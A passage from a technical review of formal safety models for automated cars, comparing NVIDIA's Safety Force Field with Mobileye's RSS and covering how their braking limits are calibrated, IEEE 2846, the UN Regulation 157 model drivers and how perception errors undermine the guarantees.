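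SFF requires each car to keep its own term at least as low as its safety procedure would. The safety procedure never enlarges the car's claimed set, so the term it produces is zero or negative. If both cars comply, the sum is zero or negative, and ρ cannot rise. Two cars that are well apart start with ρ at zero, and it stays there, so their claimed sets never overlap and they never collide. Neither car has to predict what the other will do. The "force field" is −∂ρ/∂x_A, the change in car A's state that would reduce the potential fastest.

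The proof needs a potential that changes smoothly, and the formula above does not always give one. If two cars drift together side by side, ρ can jump from zero to several seconds the instant their claimed sets touch. Nistér and colleagues suggest a function that rises steeply but smoothly just before contact. Designers have some freedom in choosing this function. *Safety Potential (SP)*, an entry in an online catalogue of risk measures for driving, notes that the measure's validity depends heavily on that choice and lists no empirical analysis of it.

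### The image of permitted commands

A car has two main controls, steering and acceleration, so SFF can show all the car's options as a flat image in which each point is one command. Steering runs from left to right, and acceleration runs from hard braking at the bottom to full acceleration at the top. Forbidden commands are red, and permitted ones are white or green. The safety procedure is a small green square near the bottom.

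In the patent application's simple model of a car, a command's effect on ρ is linear in steering and acceleration. Each neighbour whose claimed set overlaps the car's therefore rules out all commands on one side of a straight line through the image. A slow car ahead typically removes the upper part, and a car pushing in from the right removes commands that steer right. More neighbours shrink the permitted region, but it always contains the safety procedure, because that procedure does not raise ρ for any neighbour. SFF can therefore deal with neighbours one pair at a time, as RSS does, without producing contradictory demands.

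If the planner's command falls in the red area, the safety layer replaces it. In the NVIDIA engineering post *DRIVE Labs*, Ng explains that the layer picks the mix of braking and steering that least disrupts the planner's command while being at least as safe as the safety procedure. This is a form of projection, but the layer can trade braking against steering. For example, it could steer onto a clear hard shoulder if braking alone would not prevent a crash. By default, however, the layer corrects by braking without steering, according to NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Actuation Workflow*. The planner regains control once the claimed sets no longer overlap.

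### Lanes and tight gaps

RSS measures distances along and across the lane, so on ordinary roads the safety layer needs lane positions. SFF can work without them. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface*, a software reference, lists three safety procedures, all ending in a stop. By default the car holds its current steering angle, but engineers can set it to go straight or align with the road instead. Nistér and colleagues recommend following the road at motorway speeds, where a claimed set that ignored a bend would point into the next lane. At low speeds they prefer not to depend on lanes, partly because cars usually have fewer independent ways to detect a path than to detect an obstacle.

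The difference matters most when a car has to push into a slow, crowded lane. Suppose its nose is already in the new lane while its tail is still alongside the front of the car behind. The two cars overlap when measured both along the road and across it, even though there is clear space between them diagonally. The lane-based RSS rules treat this as dangerous and require the merging car to stop moving sideways. SFF compares the actual shapes. At 1 metre per second, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, so the claimed sets are short and may not touch. If they don't, the merging car can creep in while the driver behind makes room, but it must abandon the move if the sets start to overlap.

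Ng says only SFF treats steering and braking together in this way and can handle car parks and missing lane markings. This claim is strongest for merging in traffic, since the RSS rule for car parks doesn't need lanes either. SFF also takes more computing than two separate distance checks, and NVIDIA runs it on graphics processors.

SFF and RSS are more alike in how they treat pedestrians and hidden road users. An SFF designer can give an inattentive pedestrian a "safety procedure" of running in any direction as fast as possible, which makes the claimed set large. At blind corners, SFF includes hypothetical hidden road users moving at reasonable speeds, much as RSS does. The patent application gives the example of ignoring hidden drivers who would be travelling at more than twice the speed limit.

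### Cut-ins and right of way

Under RSS, a car that cuts in too closely must move back, and the driver behind must act if it does not. SFF's requirements depend only on the present geometry. The car cutting in must steer back but need not brake, since speeding up would open the gap. The car behind must brake immediately, regardless of who created the danger.

This gives the car behind a simpler instruction, but it separates the duty to act from blame. Under the patent application, fault would usually lie with the road user who did not carry out a safety procedure in time, unless the one who did was driving at an unreasonable speed.

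Another difference is that RSS sometimes requires evasive manoeuvres, whereas SFF permits a swerve that is at least as good as the safety procedure but never requires one. Nistér and colleagues explain that swerving might not work and could endanger someone else.

The two models also handle priority differently. Both follow the principle that right of way is given, not taken, but RSS builds priority into its safe distances, so a car with priority can often drive on while the other brakes. Under SFF, if two cars' claimed sets intersect, both normally have to brake hard, whatever the traffic lights show. SFF leaves the decision about who should yield to a separate layer.

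NVIDIA keeps traffic rules out of SFF so that misreading a traffic light or a local rule does not make emergency collision avoidance fail. This also lets engineers validate the layer that handles only obstacles separately from the one that handles traffic law. However, SFF alone does not make a car drive considerately, and a car could stop in the middle of a junction without breaching it. In the yielding layer, giving way means staying far enough from another road user that SFF never constrains them. This definition becomes vague in practice. If a car turns into a road and then gets stuck behind stationary traffic, at some point its duty to yield ends and the drivers behind become responsible for stopping.

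*Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator* (Suk, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares a car based on SFF with one using RSS in a simulated town with 50 other vehicles. Each car drove 50 runs of up to 5,000 time steps at each of four levels of aggression among the other drivers. When the other drivers never ignored their surroundings or red lights, the SFF car reached an average of 1.40 destinations per run, against 0.30 for the RSS car, and went longer without a crash (2,495 steps against 2,115). In the most aggressive traffic, the SFF car still reached more destinations (1.00 against 0.44), but the RSS car went longer without a crash (2,594 steps against 1,886).

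These figures are weak evidence about NVIDIA's own safety layer. NVIDIA does not publish its code, so Suk and colleagues built a version from scratch. They trained a neural network to predict the claimed sets and used the safety potential to control the car's speed continuously, without a separate layer to override a planner.

### Mobileye's charge of copying

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, introduced SFF as the first model of its kind. A week later, on 25 March 2019, Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) called it a "close replica" of RSS. Mobileye equated RSS's proper response with SFF's safety procedure, the danger threshold with the "critical moment", and response time with reaction time. It also argued that SFF reproduced all five of RSS's common-sense rules. According to Mobileye, NVIDIA had approached it in 2018 about working together on safety and then withdrew.

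Huang replied the next day at a conference in Tel Aviv that Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, was "wrong in this matter", according to Baumer (2019) in *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*. Huang said that both companies used mathematics to keep cars from causing accidents, but by different methods, and that the field should encourage new ideas.

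Mobileye is right that RSS was public first and that the two models share a basic design. Both assume limits on how road users brake, require them to respond while a collision can still be avoided, and come with a proof that no collisions occur if everyone complies. The identical 25-metre following distance is weaker evidence of copying, because it follows from comparing the stopping distances of two braking cars. The safety potential, the chain-rule argument and the joint treatment of steering and braking are real differences in method, so Mobileye's description of the innovation as "linguistic" is too harsh.

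It is unclear from the dates whether NVIDIA took the shared design from RSS. Nistér and colleagues date their underlying mathematical paper to 2017, the year RSS appeared, but NVIDIA did not announce SFF until 2019. The earliest filing behind NVIDIA's patent application is from 2 February 2018, about six months after the RSS paper.

Mobileye also complained that NVIDIA had not properly specified the safety procedure, so nobody could implement or judge the model. This was a fair criticism of the introduction, which describes the procedure mostly in general terms, but NVIDIA's patent application and software reference later gave concrete options. Someone still has to choose the braking limits, as with RSS.

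### Reachable sets and fail-safe paths

A third family of envelopes, based on reachable sets, assumes less about how other people will respond to danger. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) leaves out response times and compares what this family, RSS and SFF each count as unsafe. Under RSS, a situation is unsafe if the cars would collide while each braked at its prescribed rate. Under SFF, it is unsafe if any pair of permitted safety procedures would lead to a collision. A reachable-set check considers everything the road users could physically do, including speeding up or turning towards each other.

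Matthias Althoff, Christian Pek and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed a version for planned paths. At each planning step, the software calculates everywhere other road users could be at each future moment, within the limits of physics and an assumed set of traffic rules. It then checks that the car's next stretch of driving stays clear of all those places, and looks for a fail-safe path from the end of that stretch to a safe state, such as a standstill. If the check fails or the software finds no such path, the car falls back on its last verified path, as in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*.

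Althoff's method has an advantage over SFF because it does not need other drivers to brake when danger arises. They can do anything within the assumed limits, and the fail-safe path will still work. But the area they could reach grows quickly. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 4, then after two seconds it could be anywhere along a 24-metre stretch of road, before counting any steering. An automated car that avoided every such place could hardly drive in traffic. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) explains that Althoff's method therefore leaves out behaviour that would make the other road user solely responsible for a crash. A driver who behaves that way can still hit the automated car, even when its fail-safe path has passed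 every check.

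## How are the limits set, and how cautious do they make the car?

The RSS proof works for any response time and any acceleration and braking limits, as long as b_min is smaller than b_max, so designers cannot use it to choose the values. If the limits are too optimistic, a car can obey every rule and still hit someone who brakes harder than assumed, while overly pessimistic limits make it leave gaps so long that it holds up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. Hasuo expects the values to come from traffic law, regional custom and the vehicle's specifications, which can conflict.

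### What each limit costs

The earlier example had two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The table changes one of these values at a time. The last column gives a lane's capacity in vehicles per hour, 3,600 × 20/(d + 5), if every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap d.

| Change | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds | Vehicles per hour |
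|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 2.0 | 1,590 |
| ρ = 1 second | 56.5 m | 2.8 | 1,170 |
| a = 0 | 35.0 m | 1.8 | 1,800 |
| b_min = 6 | 22.0 m | 1.1 | 2,670 |
| b_max = 10 | 45.4 m | 2.3 | 1,430 |
| b_max unlimited | 65.4 m | 3.3 | 1,020 |

The rear car's minimum braking, b_min, has the largest effect. Raising it from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the gap and makes room for over a thousand more vehicles an hour. Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 3 metres to the gap. The car covers only 2 metres in that time, but RSS also allows for it speeding up before it brakes. With b_max unlimited, the car treats every vehicle ahead as already stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

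The same limits also make the car more cautious as speed rises, since braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 10 metres per second, the standard values give a gap of 14.1 metres, or 1.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second, they give 79.1 metres, or 2.6 seconds, and the lane's capacity falls from about 1,880 vehicles an hour to about 1,280.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_min for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical driver, and different values for wet or icy roads. A higher b_min allows a shorter gap, but that gap is safe only if the car can brake that hard. Suppose a car keeps the 22-metre gap for b_min = 6, but worn tyres or a heavy load limit its braking to 4. If the car in front makes an emergency stop at 8, the rear car could hit it at 12 metres per second, or 44 kilometres an hour.

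### Fitting the limits to recorded driving

One way to choose values is to look at how people drive. In *Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) calibrated RSS on 200 cut-ins from a study of everyday driving in Shanghai. In each, the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if neither car changed speed, had fallen below 3 seconds. They then simulated these events with the human driver replaced by an adaptive cruise control that followed RSS. The average time to collision was 2.86 seconds longer than with the human drivers, but only 0.94 seconds longer than with the same cruise control without RSS. On this measure, about two-thirds of the improvement came from the cruise control.

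*Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) used 6,146 recordings of motorway following from the same Shanghai study, 223 of them safety-critical. A later evaluation, *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025), calls RSS "overly conservative" in such traffic and changes the maximum-acceleration term to shorten the distance. In the standard case, changing this term could shorten the distance by at most 5.4 metres, the difference between the first and third rows of the table.

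In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) tested how often RSS would brake for vehicles in neighbouring lanes during ordinary driving. They used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways near Cologne, and found 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes. When they replaced the rear vehicle's driver with a simulated RSS driver, it braked in 786 cases, or 0.3%. Conflicts are likely to be much more common within a lane. A driver one second behind the next car at 20 metres per second leaves 20 metres, half of what the standard values require. Even the more permissive values that Mattas and colleagues assumed (ρ = 0.75 s, a = 3 m/s² and both braking limits at 6 m/s²) require 23.8 metres.

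Other researchers try to avoid fixed values. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) fits the limits to recordings of both safe and dangerous driving in Los Angeles, so that the method does not need data from many crashes. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts the motion of other vehicles, keeps a fixed response time of 0.8 seconds on highways but infers acceleration and braking limits from how surrounding vehicles have been moving.

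All such fitting relies on everyday recordings, which show how hard people usually brake, but b_max has to cover how hard they might brake. If calm traffic suggested a b_max of 5 m/s², the standard gap would shrink to 25.4 metres, which is 15 metres too short when the car in front makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s². Fitting is better for checking whether a set of limits would annoy other drivers than for checking whether it is safe.

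### IEEE 2846 and its missing numbers

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) issued the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. It lists common driving situations and, for each, the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model such as RSS. According to an overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022), when a car follows another vehicle, the developer has to make an assumption about how hard that vehicle might brake. If there is also a vehicle behind, the developer has to assume a longest response time, a highest acceleration and a lowest braking rate for it. For pedestrians crossing the road, the assumptions include a top speed and a response time.

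The standard gives each of these limits as a symbol without a value. The developer must choose values that cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as technically possible and having a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. A literature review that accompanies the standard summarises 30 documents, in which the speeds of people crossing at junctions range from an average of 1.5 metres per second on a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 for someone running across illegally. The higher figure is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. A car that allowed for it everywhere would have to drive very slowly through towns, but the standard does not say what speed between the two a developer should assume.

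IEEE 2846 also sets no pass or fail criteria, and its scope excludes errors in perception and prediction. A companion document, IEEE 3321, describes ways to find and validate values, but it too leaves the choice to the developer. In 2022, the working group looked for numbers in existing regulation and found two. Germany allowed an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, which gives the 45.4-metre gap in the table. The other number, in UN Regulation 157, applies to the automated car's own braking, which counts as an emergency manoeuvre above 5 metres per second squared.

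An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds lane changes and more types of road user but does not change this approach. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. In early December 2026, IEEE still listed the 2022 standard as active, with the amendment attached and no further project authorised.

### The model drivers in UN Regulation 157

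United Nations regulators set the limits differently in their first rules for cars that drive without constant supervision. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, originally at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and requires the car to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide what is preventable, testers can simulate a model driver in the same situation. If the model driver avoids the crash, the automated car should too. The manufacturer may use any planner that meets this standard.

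For cut-ins, the regulation also requires the car to avoid a crash if the time to collision exceeds v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed between the two cars. The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 is the time the car needs to notice the danger and build up its braking. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The requirement applies once the other car's wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, and only if that car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

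The first model driver, described as "competent and careful", ignores a neighbouring car until it strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to react. It never steers, but it brakes at up to 7.6 metres per second squared if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

Mattas and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, argued that this driver only reacts to emergencies, while good drivers anticipate them. RSS was one candidate for an improved model, and they proposed another, the fuzzy safety model, which the regulation later adopted as its second model driver. It replaces the sharp line between safe and dangerous with a scale from 0 to 1. The scale starts to rise from 0 when comfortable braking would no longer be enough if the car ahead braked hard, and it reaches 1 when only maximum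 braking would be enough. With the values in their tests and both cars at 20 metres per second, the fuzzy driver begins to slow at a gap of about 57 metres. It brakes at about 1.5 metres per second squared when the gap is 40 metres, at 3 when it is 22 metres, and at up to 6 if a collision is imminent. An RSS driver with their values does not brake until the gap shrinks to 23.8 metres, and then brakes hard.

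The comparison used the 99 most severe cut-ins in the German recordings. Human drivers had avoided a crash in all of them, so a good model should classify every case as preventable. RSS and the fuzzy model did so, but the competent and careful driver model crashed in 9 cases and the regulation's formula in 14. The human drivers in those cases avoided a crash by braking earlier, and never braked harder than 3 metres per second squared.

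The fuzzy driver's caution led to needless braking in ordinary traffic. It braked needlessly in 15,782 of the 243,897 pairs where nobody changed lanes (6.5%), about twenty times as often as RSS. The competent and careful driver did so on three occasions. But the fuzzy driver mostly braked gently, much as real drivers do, while RSS braked much harder, in one case slowing by 25 metres per second. A sudden stop for no visible reason may be more dangerous to the traffic behind than many small slowdowns.

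In some simulated cut-ins, the RSS driver also crashed because it braked. The other car was drifting over slowly from close by, and the RSS driver would have passed it safely at a constant speed. This finding applies more to the version of RSS in the tests than to the original. The tested version required firm braking whenever stopping sideways motion did not end the danger, whereas the original requires evasive braking only if a forecast shows that it would prevent the crash. The comparison is also limited because Mattas and colleagues were testing their own model, assumed the values instead of fitting them, and let their RSS driver brake at up to 7.6 metres per second squared, against 6 for the fuzzy driver.

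Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both model drivers on harder cases, using 38 near-crash cut-ins from a large US driving study. They removed the driver's braking from each recording and let the model take over. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a collision.

The competent and careful driver reacted in 34 events, later than the human in 27 of them, and crashed in three. In those three, the other car moved sideways quickly, but the model reacts only after the other car reaches a fixed position and a fixed delay passes, however urgent the situation is. The fuzzy driver never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by more than 2 seconds in five of them, and once for a car two lanes away.

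If approval is based on a model driver that reacts too slowly, automated cars are excused from crashes that people avoid, while an overcautious model may mean they have to prevent crashes that no person could. Olleja and colleagues doubt that the people in their sample were especially careful drivers, since two-thirds were under 35, which makes the slow model look worse. But the sample contained only near-crashes, so every driver in it had avoided a crash by definition.

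*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) ran the model drivers on recorded situations and on versions of them reduced to a few parameters, and found that the simplification could change how the models performed.

### Who should choose the values?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the limits, because the limits determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. Mobileye still held this view in *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023), which compares the limits to speed limits. Each country could decide whether to require longer gaps or favour smoother traffic.

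Mattas and colleagues argue that if regulators set arbitrary rules for how a car must drive, manufacturers may have to build cars that drive worse, harming safety as well as traffic flow. They prefer to specify which crashes a car must be able to avoid and let the manufacturer work out how, although they accept that meeting this requirement is a poor guide to how many accidents the car will have overall.

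The newest international rules give manufacturers still more discretion. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must show through audited safety processes, credible testing and structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and must monitor it in service, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). A UN official told Xinhua that major car markets, including the United States, China and the EU, had backed the regulation. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), noted that the draft relied on such a safety case instead of a single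 performance threshold. A manufacturer that uses RSS would therefore have to justify its own choice of b_max.

Industry also dominates the standards work. In May 2026, all eight voting members of the IEEE 2846 group were companies. They included NVIDIA, Waymo and Zoox, but not Mobileye. Regulators occasionally attended as observers.

If each manufacturer chooses its own b_max, two cars can collide even though each keeps to its own limits. Suppose one company's car follows at 40.4 metres because it assumes that cars ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s². The car in front comes from a company that allows braking at up to 10 m/s², the figure used in the German rule. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 6 metres per second. The front car is formally at fault for braking too hard under the first company's values, but under the second's the rear car was following too closely. Evidence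 about a single car can't solve this problem, because the proof that universal compliance prevents collisions requires every car to share one b_max, which is a strong reason for a regulator to set it.

There is less reason to standardize the rear car's own response time and b_min, because the car in front does not need to know either value. Manufacturers could choose them separately, provided that someone checks that each car can respond and brake as its manufacturer claims.

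## What has to be true for the guarantee to hold?

The guarantee is conditional. The RSS lemma in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), for example, covers only responses that start while the safety condition is true. On a real road, five things have to be true:

- The car starts from a safe state.
- It can brake as hard as the formula assumes.
- Other road users stay within the assumed limits.
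- The map or lane geometry is right.
- The car detects every relevant obstacle and measures its position and speed correctly.

### A safe start

The RSS proof starts from parked cars and shows that every later state is safe as long as everyone complies with the rules. In traffic, a car can enter an unsafe state through no fault of its own, for example when another car cuts in, or when the car ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary one.

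Late detection has the same effect. With the standard values from earlier (ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 and b_min = 4 metres per second squared), a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 65.4 metres to be sure of stopping for a stationary object. If its sensors first detect the object at 50 metres, the car is already too close. In the worst case, if it brakes at only the required minimum, b_min, it hits the object at 11 metres per second. Braking harder may still prevent the crash, but the proof does not cover it.

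### Grip, slopes and curves

In RSS, b_min is a fixed number, but how hard a car can brake depends on the road as well as the brakes. On level ground the deceleration limit is μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. If rain cuts μ from 0.8 to 0.4, the braking distance from 20 metres per second, v²/(2μg), doubles from 25 to 51 metres, not counting the distance travelled during the response time. Rain also lengthens the front car's braking distance, but the required gap still grows. Halving both cars' braking limits in the standard example raises the minimum gap from 40.4 to 70.5 metres.

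Koopman and colleagues describe other conditions that can reduce braking. On a downhill slope at angle θ, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forward, which leaves a braking rate of g(μ cos θ − sin θ). On a wet 10% slope, the braking distance grows from the 51 metres to 68. On a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. At 20 metres per second on a bend with a radius of 150 metres, turning takes 2.7 metres per second squared. A level wet road can supply 3.9 in total, which leaves 2.9 for braking because the two forces act at right angles. Brakes also fade when they overheat, and a splash from a puddle can weaken them. Two cars on the same stretch of road may also have different grip. In snow, the front car might brake on a cleared tyre track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

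These differences greatly affect the gap. Koopman and colleagues calculate it for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, where the front car can brake at up to 1 g. If the rear car can count on braking at 0.6 g, it needs 40.5 metres. At 0.4 g it needs 70.3 metres, and at 0.1 g it needs 338 metres. At 0.05 g, on ice, it needs 695 metres, a gap no one would tolerate on a dry road.

Their solution is to divide driving conditions into many small sets, which they call micro operational design domains, or μODDs. One might cover flat, dry motorway and another icy hills. Each has its own limits and its own proof, and the car switches between them as conditions change. It has to switch before it reaches ice. A car following at 40.5 metres on dry road would be about 655 metres too close as soon as it reached ice, where it needs 695 metres. The paper's example is a bridge in near-freezing weather,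 where the car should slow down in advance even if it has no direct information about the surface.

### Other drivers and the shape of the road

RSS assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_max, but the car behind cannot check this. Owners fit better brakes and tyres, and some materials have a coefficient of friction above 1, so 1 g cannot be treated in a proof as a physical limit without also restricting which tyres people may use.

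A front car can also break the guarantee's assumptions by stopping without braking. This removes the guarantee but does not make a collision certain. Suppose the front car hits a fallen boulder and stops instantly, 40.4 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. If the rear car uses its full response time and then brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it crashes at 14 metres per second. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it stops within 38 metres and avoids the crash.

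Even small errors in lane geometry can do harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If that vehicle is in the same lane and there is no time to change lanes, the car must start braking at 3 metres per second squared. If it is on the roadside, no strong braking is needed. The two positions are 5 metres apart, so confusing them is an error of only 3.3% of the distance, which would pass many accuracy tests. RSS avoids this mistake by measuring sideways position relative to the lane, but it then depends on knowing where the lane is, and road works can put a map out of date overnight. SFF is less exposed to this risk because it can work without lanes at low speeds.

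### Misses, ghosts and wrong measurements

Every formula in an envelope takes the car's perception as its input. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which public investigation reports exist. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person's presence. These failures did not necessarily cause each crash, but no following-distance rule could have helped with an object that was missing from its input.

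Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dangerous error. In a safety-critical miss, the car treats a dangerous situation as safe. In a safety-critical ghost, it treats a safe situation as dangerous, and may brake hard at speed in front of another car. They expect ordinary measurement errors to rarely cause either, because a comfortable driving style keeps the car well above the minimum distances. That argument depends on the planner's driving style, although the proof is meant to hold for any planner. If a learned planner habitually drives close to the limit, small measurement errors are much more likely to cause a miss or a ghost.

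Nistér and colleagues handle measurement errors in SFF with confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true values. The software calculates with the worst end of each range, such as the nearest possible position and the highest possible speed towards the car. The same method works for RSS. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second measures the car in front as 44 to 48 metres away, travelling at 18 to 20 metres per second. At the midpoints, the required gap is 42.8 metres and the actual gap is 46, so the car appears safe. At the worst values, the required gap is 45.1 metres and the actual gap may be only 44, so the car must respond. The proof then holds for every combination of values inside the ranges. Less accurate sensors give wider ranges, so the car must keep a larger gap.

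### Three perception systems and a vote

Confidence intervals do not help when the car misses an object, detects one that is not there or mistakes a pedestrian for a post. To handle these errors, Nistér and colleagues propose using at least three perception systems. The safety layer works out the permitted commands separately for each system and allows a command if the majority permit it. The systems can therefore disagree about what is on the road as long as most of them permit the same command. But if only one of three systems correctly detects a pedestrian, the other two can outvote it. Braking whenever any of the three detects danger would reduce the number of missed hazards, but the car would brake more often for objects that are not there.

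Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a similar vote for RSS and calculate its reliability. Let p be the highest probability that any one system has a safety-critical miss in an hour of driving, and assume the same limit applies to ghosts. The vote fails only if at least two systems make the same kind of error together. If errors were independent, any given pair would do so with probability at most p². They multiply this by a constant, c, to allow for some correlation between errors. With three possible pairs and two kinds of error, the probability that the vote fails is at most 6cp².

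To reach one failure in a billion hours with c = 1, each system can fail no more than about once in 77,000 hours. Testing each one therefore takes on the order of 100,000 hours of driving instead of a billion. Engineers can reuse recorded driving for these tests because the car's decisions have little effect on what its sensors detect.

The weak point is c. Two systems that just met this standard would, if independent, fail together about once in 6 billion hours. If c were really 100, they would fail together a hundred times as often, or once in 60 million hours, and a test of 100,000 hours would almost certainly not reveal the difference. The case for a small c therefore has to rest on how the sensors work. Radar copes with bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Cameras and lidar both suffer in fog. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue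 that they fail differently, since a camera may miss an object while lidar reports one that isn't there, but this is only partly true because fog can also make lidar lose returns, as Bansal and colleagues note, so both sensors may miss the same car.

### A lidar detector with a provable range

*Perception Simplex* uses a detector simple enough for engineers to calculate what it can detect instead of estimating how often it fails. The detector only has to locate obstacles, because a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is.

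A lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams. For each column of returns, the software starts at the bottom and calculates the slope between each point and the next. On level ground the slope is 0°, and on an upright surface it is 90°. If the slope changes by more than 10°, the software marks an obstacle.

When two neighbouring beams hit an upright object, the slope changes from 0° along the ground to some angle α between the last point on the ground and the first on the object, and then to 90° along the object. These two changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, far above the threshold. The detector therefore always finds an upright object tall enough to catch two beams. The beams spread apart with distance, so a more distant object has to be taller to catch two. Bansal and colleagues summarise this as a bound, y ≥ kx + m, where y is the object's height, x is its distance,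 and k and m depend on the lidar and how it is mounted.

The bound leads to a speed limit. Someone first decides how tall an obstacle must be before the car has to avoid it. The bound then gives the distance at which detection is certain, and after subtracting a safety margin this leaves a stopping distance D. The highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the car's braking rate and L is the computing delay. In the paper's simulation, the obstacle is the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. With a = 7.5 metres per second squared and L = 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres an hour. This corresponds to a stopping distance of only 21 metres, although the lidar's range is 100. The worst delays measured in the safety layer's two components add up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit slightly, to 17.4. A wet road that allowed braking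 at only 3.9 metres per second squared would lower it to 12.8.

The guarantee holds only if enough light returns from the object, which rules out some very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces, as well as deliberate deception of the sensor. The object must also be wide enough, which means at least 17 centimetres at 75 metres for the lidar on Waymo's cars. At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the object. Weather is the most serious problem. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. In dense fog, a lidar with a 100-metre range would reach only 1 metre, but the simulated car's lowest beam hits the ground 3.9 metres away, so the detector could not work at all. The proof also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and only the step that separates obstacles from ground, not the later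 steps that group points and filter out noise.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings. Of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic check flagged 163 as possible misses. They inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the software splitting one vehicle into two, which left no real misses. This is a good sign, but many of the 7,565 are the same objects in successive frames. The result is therefore weak evidence about very rare failures, and the case for the detector depends mainly on the geometry.

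In simulation, researchers removed an obstacle from the output of the main driving software, Baidu's Apollo, and varied the car's starting speed and distance from the obstacle. Below 17.71 metres per second, the car crashed only when it started too close for even immediate braking to prevent a collision. Above that speed, it crashed more often than it did with immediate braking.

*Perception Simplex* protects only against missed obstacles. If a deer jumps into the road and the main system does not detect it, the safety layer brakes. Once the main system detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it, because the layer cannot determine whether swerving or braking would cause a worse crash. RSS or SFF has to handle a planner that detects an obstacle and drives into it anyway, so the two kinds of protection complement each other.

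### When one error defeats both

If a safety layer relies on the planner's own network, as in the red-light example, it cannot catch an object that the network misses. Suppose the network misses an object once in 100,000 hours. If the layer has its own detector, which independently misses one object in a thousand, both miss the same object only once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of the network's misses have a cause that also makes the second detector fail, such as fog or dirt on a shared sensor, the combined rate rises to about once in 9 million hours. Nearly all of those failures come from the shared cause. Once two detectors are fairly good, removing shared causes of failure does more for safety than improving either detector.

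In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues prove more generally that a safety layer loses its guarantee if it uses the output of any component that the detector it checks also depends on. Running several copies of one program does not help, because they all make the same mistakes.

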